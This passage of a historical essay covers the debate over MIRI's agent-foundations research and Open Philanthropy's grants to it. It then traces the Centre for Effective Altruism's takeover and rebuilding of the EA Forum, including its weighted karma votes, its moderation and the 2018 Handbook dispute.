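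Soares conceded that AIXI had had little influence, but said this was because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories helped engineers choose the right tools and tell whether they were making progress. These comparisons show that basic theory can be very useful, but they are less help in deciding which new theory to fund, because everyone already knows which of the old theories succeeded.

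Kaj Sotala made a more modest comparison, between HRAD and temporal logic. Programs that run several processes at once often fail because the processes interfere with each other or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it", and then check a design against them. The logic is useful even though it describes only part of a program. HRAD might likewise help without describing a whole AI, which would avoid some of Dewey's objections to complete axioms.

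In another reply, Wei Dai worried that Christiano's alternative to MIRI's approach looked better only because it had received less criticism. He estimated that people had discussed it online at most a tenth as much as MIRI's. Christiano answered that his ideas were easier to criticize because he was already writing code, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. As an example, he said that Solomonoff induction has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. Dai still objected that an AI whose overseer forbids dangerous techniques may lose to a rival whose overseer doesn't care.

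Dai's objection is a good reason to be unsure about the 75 percent, but the same uncertainty applies to HRAD. Dewey replied that he found Christiano's arguments for his own approach more solid than the arguments for HRAD, even though almost no one else was arguing for Christiano's approach. Dewey had struggled to understand any case for HRAD more detailed than the simple one he had written down.

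A commenter then pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or now favoured it as a route to safety. Two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, also worked at OpenAI, which had received a grant from Open Philanthropy, apparently without similar scrutiny from people inclined to doubt its approach. Someone replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and later moved away from it, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. The commenter answered with a list of people who wrote on MIRI's research forum. Christiano's history weakens the charge of bias in the MIRI review, but it doesn't explain why the OpenAI grant was reviewed more gently. The person defending the advisers agreed that the public account of that grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy.

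### Larger grants and later arguments

Three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was close to the amount it had decided against giving in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) says the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now had stronger reason to think the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

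Because of the grant, Lewis lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. Shulman had him send the money to MIRI. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750, bringing general support to about $14.6 million, including the first two grants.

MIRI meanwhile moved away from the programme Dewey had assessed. About half its researchers had started on a machine learning agenda in 2016. In late 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research and said it would keep most of the results private. Hoskin, who had donated for years, declined to give that December because he could no longer see what his money would fund. MIRI reported in 2020 that the new research had largely failed, and in 2024 it prioritised policy and public communication.

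The argument about HRAD continued partly because people had different claims in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four of them in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. The most modest is that HRAD produces some useful knowledge, whether or not it deserves priority. Another, which MIRI staff made most often, is that researchers are too confused about reasoning and agency to make AI safe, and that HRAD reduces the confusion. The other two depend on HRAD producing a precise theory, which would be used either to build a safe AI from scratch or to predict how any AI will behave.

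Rice and Manheim read Dewey as attacking the claims that need a precise theory, and found no MIRI researcher who had claimed that HRAD would predict the behaviour of any given AI. They also quoted a comment from Dewey's thread, which they attribute to Soares, that HRAD should help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. The argument that HRAD reduces confusion can hold even if nobody can apply the axioms to a neural network, but it is harder to test. Other critics replied that research on machine learning reduces confusion too, and that a rough theory may be too far from real systems to help make them safe.

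Ngo, whose retrospective links to Dewey's post, thinks Open Philanthropy should have funded MIRI to excess. MIRI saw the danger years before prestigious institutions did, which he takes as strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply. Yet in 2017, by his count, MIRI got $3.75 million while university groups got almost $10 million and OpenAI got $30 million. He accuses Dewey of deferring to AI researchers who did not yet take the risk seriously.

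That is only partly fair. Dewey did prefer research that would attract AI researchers, but he also relied on advisers who took the risk seriously, and on his own view that HRAD would not apply. Someone can also see a danger early without knowing which mathematics will avert it. Dai, who had questioned Dewey's reasoning in 2017, told Ngo that MIRI had made serious strategic errors of its own, including a plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answered that the plan began with solving the theory, so it could fail without doing much damage. The OpenAI comparison is more awkward for Open Philanthropy if Ngo is right in *What just happened?* that safety researchers sped up AI.

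### Dewey's prediction in 2026

Dewey thought HRAD was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of his day. Advanced AI did come soon and in that form, and companies now build the leading systems by training very large neural networks on human writing and then on feedback. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was least likely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and ten years later AI is well along that path. One early contributor to the mathematics told Ngo that it had little connection to the AIs people are now developing.

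This supports Dewey's doubts about whether HRAD would apply. His 20 percent estimate assumed that HRAD had first reached a high level of maturity, which it never did, so this doesn't test the estimate. MIRI's supporters could also say that developers' reliance on systems they don't understand is what MIRI feared. Dai had hoped that HRAD might draw mainstream research away from such systems. Another commenter on Dewey's post thought that very unlikely and has so far been right.

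Dewey's confidence in learning from humans has held up fairly well too, though the problem remains unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Another researcher quit a safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also says that language models and progress in aligning them have made the problem look easier, but its guess is that researchers have done only 10 to 20 percent of the work. These are informed opinions, not measurements of whether today's methods would control a much more capable system.

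Current training also differs from what Dewey proposed. He wanted people to demonstrate or approve the reasoning itself, rather than train a system to maximize a reward. Companies now do a lot of reward training, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes a set of tests, regardless of its reasoning. The usefulness of today's models shows that machine learning can pick up much of what people want, but it is weaker evidence for Dewey's safety argument, which depended on people endorsing each step.

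## How CEA took over the forum and replaced it

On 2 July 2017, in the same month that Dewey posted his doubts about MIRI, CEA announced in *Changes to the EA Forum* that the volunteers were giving it primary responsibility for the site. The movement had grown a great deal, and the volunteers no longer wanted to coordinate the technical upkeep. Carey added in a comment that he had moved towards research and that, with CEA now larger, it no longer made sense for him to manage the forum.

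CEA expected to run the site much as before. Trike Apps continued to host it for free, and volunteers from Rethink Charity continued to help with maintenance. Two CEA staff members, Julia Wise and Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, replaced Raible and Woodman as moderators. Wise asked for more moderators, especially from outside CEA, and by the following July two outsiders, Howie Lempel and Denise Melchin, were moderating with her.

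### Objections to the handover

CEA also planned to move the forum to forum.effectivealtruism.org, so it would share a domain with the movement's introductory website. A user called Josh objected. The introductory site was meant to welcome newcomers, whereas the forum was detailed, sometimes controversial and sometimes unfriendly. He feared that the forum would become as shallow as the EA Facebook page, or would put newcomers off the main site. After more than a week without an answer, he edited his comment to press for one.

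In the replies to *Changes to the EA Forum*, CEA said the existing addresses were confusing, because effective-altruism.com was the forum and effectivealtruism.com had been the site for a book, *Doing Good Better*. It thought people could distinguish an organisation from what its users write, as they do with the start-up investor Y Combinator and its discussion site, Hacker News. The forum was already the fourth Google result for "effective altruism", so curious newcomers would find it anyway. CEA had no plans to add links from the main site or to market the forum differently.

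Those plans changed within a year. In July 2018 CEA wrote that the forum could be "an excellent way to onboard newer people". CEA hoped eventually to show logged-out visitors a collection of core reading, and to link to the forum more prominently once the standard of discussion was secure. Josh was therefore right to worry about newcomers, though the web address had little to do with it.

Another user asked whether CEA would now forbid posts it considered unhelpful to the movement, as the moderators of the EA Facebook group seemed to do. CEA replied that the Facebook group needed moderators to screen posts because it had more than 13,000 members and no downvotes, and that when they rejected a post, it was almost always for being irrelevant. The forum used votes and the karma threshold instead. CEA said it would keep enforcing the existing rules and didn't expect readers to assume that every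 post represented CEA's opinion.

### The choice of software

Trike then confirmed that it would have to stop hosting and maintaining the forum at the end of 2018. CEA's programmers were unfamiliar with the old code, which had already limited what they could improve. They considered four options:

- customising ready-made discussion software;
- repairing the old code or moving it to a new server;
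- adapting the software of LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of LessWrong;
- writing something new.

CEA chose LessWrong 2.0, which had been running for nearly a year. CEA had found no ready-made product that suited the forum as well, and writing a new one would have repeated much of the LessWrong team's work. Trike advised against keeping the old code, which it considered brittle and hard to run anywhere else. The LessWrong team had also moved its own archive off a very similar system, so CEA could be more confident that the forum's posts would survive the transfer.

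The main risk was that the software was new and had neither a large company nor many outside programmers supporting it. CEA arranged formal support from the LessWrong team, which worked near CEA's developers in Berkeley, and planned to change as little of the code as possible. The resulting forum looked so much like LessWrong that one user complained that they couldn't tell the sites apart after scrolling past the logo.

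### Weighted votes

On the old forum every vote counted for one point. On the new one, a vote's weight depended on the voter's karma, and anyone could cast a "strong" vote by holding the button down. These are some of the steps on the scale that CEA published:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
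| 25,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 16 |

A user with 1,000 karma could add 2 points with a normal vote or 6 with a strong one, while a new user added 1 either way. The differences among established users were smaller. A strong vote from someone with 5,000 karma was worth 8 points, and nobody had yet reached the next step, at 10,000.

Every post started with a normal vote from its author, who could change it to a strong vote. A person with 1,000 karma could therefore give their own post 6 points before anyone else had read it. CEA said it would watch for people who gave strong votes to everything they wrote.

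CEA weighted votes because it thought the movement should have particularly high standards of discussion, and that people who had contributed a lot should have more say about quality than someone who had just opened an account. It listed "elitist" karma among the possible drawbacks and said it did not want "a tyranny of a few users". It hoped that the variety of views among high-karma users would prevent this, but nothing in the system preserved the variety that existed in 2018. Established users' votes also gave other people more karma, which made those people's own votes heavier, so any outlook that most established users shared could become more dominant over time.

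One commenter was more concerned about copying LessWrong. Votes affect what people feel like writing as well as what they read, and the commenter doubted that anyone on either team understood those effects. If two different voting systems each discourage 10 percent of good comments, but only 1 percent are discouraged by both, most of what one site loses can still appear on the other. If both sites use the same system, they may both lose the same 10 percent. The commenter suggested ranking by the average vote instead of the total, or hiding the scores.

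Another user pointed out that any voting system would resemble some other site's. The old forum already counted votes the way the EA subreddit did, and a system of likes would resemble Facebook. CEA replied that it had seen the shared code as a way to reduce technical risk, but accepted that both sites would also share any design faults. It saw good reasons to vary the features later, but wanted to finish the move first. That order was sensible, since Trike's deadline was a few months away and the harm from karma was still a guess.

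According to its *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), CEA eventually replaced the voting question "How much do you like this overall?" with "Is this a valuable contribution?", and users could already mark agreement without casting a karma vote. Bensinger had raised much the same problem in 2014, before Carey settled the wording of the original buttons.

### The front page and the moderators

By 2018 the old front page listed the newest posts first. The new one ranked posts by upvotes and engagement, using a formula adapted from Hacker News. CEA expected good posts to stay visible for longer because weak ones would no longer push them down the page. Users could then share rough ideas and links without feeling they were wasting other people's space. But the ranking also made votes more important just as some users' votes began to carry more weight.

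CEA separated posts about the movement from posts about how to do good. Aaron Gertler (2018), in *What's Changing With the New Forum?*, explained that organisational news and arguments about the community would go in a Community section, so that newcomers would see the ideas first. Posts that fitted both sections would go to Community by default. In his first draft, Gertler wrote that front-page posts should be useful even to people who knew only the basics. A user called Richard asked where a post on AI safety would go if it was written for readers who already understood machine learning. CEA answered that it belonged on the front page, and Gertler rewrote the description.

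The separation was hard to maintain. CEA's *Mistakes we've made* says that Community posts began to grow faster than other posts in April 2022. The problem became acute in early 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement. People came to see the forum as "the place for drama", and downvotes doubled. CEA had been ranking Community posts lower on the front page, but this wasn't enough, so it moved them from the main list to their own section. It says downvotes then returned to normal.

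CEA also wanted moderators to do more than remove spam. In July 2018 it was considering paying them to give detailed feedback on posts. By the launch it had decided to be "a little more active", mostly by praising good contributions, and expected to delete comments very rarely. Some users had told CEA that posting was intimidating because replies contained a lot of criticism and few suggestions. Gertler therefore asked critics to help repair an idea's weak points as well as identify them. CEA offered monthly prizes of $999, $500 and $200 for the best posts, initially for three months. The four moderators and the three users with the most karma would choose the winners.

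### Whether CEA could stay neutral

CEA told users that it had its own view of which causes deserved priority, but that the forum "should reflect the community". It said it would moderate for good discussion "rather than any particular conclusions", and published its moderation policy before the launch, in *Additional plans for the new EA Forum*. Moderators would also choose which collections of posts to promote to newcomers, and CEA thought its own *Effective Altruism Handbook* would be a good choice.

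The Handbook had caused a dispute two months before CEA made this promise. Max Dalton (2018) introduced a new edition that May in *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, and he hoped it would become a reference point for people new to the movement. He and Stefan Schubert chose the articles and talks after consulting Carey, who edited the first edition.

The first comments on the forum were mostly about typos and formatting, while users on Facebook criticized the contents. One forum user then admitted keeping quiet so as not to "rock the boat", and calculated that AI took up 45.7 percent of the pages about causes. More than half of each article on global poverty and animal welfare explained why a reader might not choose that cause. In the movement's survey, only 16 percent of respondents had named AI as their top cause. Among those with full-time nonprofit jobs, 11 percent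 had named AI and 44 percent had named poverty.

Another user replied that nonprofit workers in general were a poor guide to the people most involved in effective altruism. They counted the staff of 17 organisations that had posted updates in the movement's newsletter. About 66 percent worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22 percent on global poverty and 12 percent on animals. The user argued that if the Handbook was supposed to reflect how these people spent their time, 45 percent for AI was about right. The user added that these people favoured AI because they had better access to the arguments, and that the arguments did support it.

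The headcount left out people who worked on poverty for governments or ordinary development charities, as well as animal groups such as the Good Food Institute, which described itself as applying effective altruism. It also counted all 15 of CEA's staff under the far future. The user who made it called it a rough sample and doubted that it should decide how to divide the pages. The first critic conceded that the survey had a similar problem, because choosing whose opinions count already assumes an answer about what the movement is. Neither the headcount nor the survey could settle the right proportions, but readers needed to know whose judgement the selection reflected. Several critics would have preferred a title like "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

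Dalton apologised for not consulting more widely. He said CEA had not meant to present AI safety as the only thing worth doing, and had included three articles on AI because people misunderstand it more easily than global health. But he told another commenter that CEA's best guess was to focus on improving the long-term future, and that "this explains the calls that we made in the handbook". The second explanation supports the critics, since it means CEA let its own ranking of causes shape a general introduction to the movement.

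He promised to label the Handbook clearly as CEA's project and finished a round of smaller changes that month. CEA then postponed a third edition because of a leadership change and work on the new forum. It later agreed that the 2018 edition had "actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff". It also admitted that from late 2017 to early 2021 the reading list on the movement's main website had covered several long-term causes but not global poverty, the most popular cause in the survey.

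CEA behaved better as the forum's moderator than as the Handbook's editor. Critics made their case in the comments on CEA's announcement, and CEA made changes in response. When a user suggested linking to the new edition from the forum's sidebar, Dalton said he would wait until more people wanted to promote it. But even if moderators treat every argument fairly, the forum's owner can still choose one-sided reading for newcomers, and votes on individual posts won't correct that choice.

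### The archive and the forum today

CEA had hoped to switch sites by early September 2018, but the old address was still in use until late October. The EA Newsletter (2018) announced the full launch for 7 November. CEA planned to carry over posts, comments, accounts and karma, redirect old links, and keep old posts open for comments. Users who had earned karma from one-point votes on the old site therefore started with heavier votes on the new one.

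The old posts were easy to overlook. To compile *Collection of good 2012-2017 EA forum posts*, a user called saulius (2020) skimmed the titles of everything from those years and listed the posts that still seemed useful. He warned readers not to rely on karma, because the older posts had received one-point votes from a smaller readership. The list includes Dewey's post on MIRI, which Ngo was still citing in 2026, and Hoskin's yearly reviews of AI charities. In the comments, readers added other old essays that they still used in their thinking.

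CEA still runs the forum, with far fewer staff than before. Usage fell throughout 2024 and then steadied. In June 2025 CEA put the cost at about $600,000 a year, for the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. A commenter estimated that users spent about 240 hours a day on the site, at roughly $6 an hour, and doubted that they would pay that much themselves. Another replied that what matters is how much good people do because of what they read, and valued his own reading at $400 an hour or more. Both calculations depend heavily on guesses, but they show that the forum's daily audience is small.

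Sarah Cheng (2026), in *Moving on from the EA Forum*, wrote that CEA had cut the forum's staff from about five to about two while stopping the decline in engagement. CEA's main aim in 2025 was growth, and she came to doubt that this suited the forum. She would have preferred a smaller, healthier community to a larger one "more like the rest of the internet". She also no longer trusted the community to correct itself under the hands-off management of 2021. Her successor, Toby Tremlett, wants the forum to serve people already committed to effective altruism. He has proposed measuring this partly by the share of people in EA jobs who visit at least monthly. By autumn 2026 the team consisted of Tremlett and one developer.

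The arrangement with LessWrong is also ending. In June 2026 CEA's *EA Forum Update* announced a new codebase, because the old one had become slow to change and expensive to host. The first pages to move account for a little over 80 percent of traffic, and CEA expects moving the rest to take 12 to 18 months. The new codebase will make it easier for the forum to differ from LessWrong, as the commenter who worried about shared voting errors had wanted, but CEA will have to maintain it with less than one full-time engineer.

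AI is now one of the forum's main subjects, though its exact share of posts is hard to establish. In 2025 Matt Brooks collected the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and published a one-sentence summary of each month from January to August 2025. Six of the eight summaries mention AI, but they are impressions rather than counts. His keyword data also show other interests. In July "nematode" was a more popular term than "existential risk", apparently because people concerned about animal suffering had become more vocal.

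One newcomer, surprised by how much AI there was, found at least six threads about it among the eleven on the front page. That share is well above the 31 percent of respondents who named AI risk as their top cause in the movement's 2024 survey, in which 29 percent named global poverty and health. But eleven threads are a tiny sample, and the front page reflects what readers respond to more than what people post, because votes and engagement affect the order.
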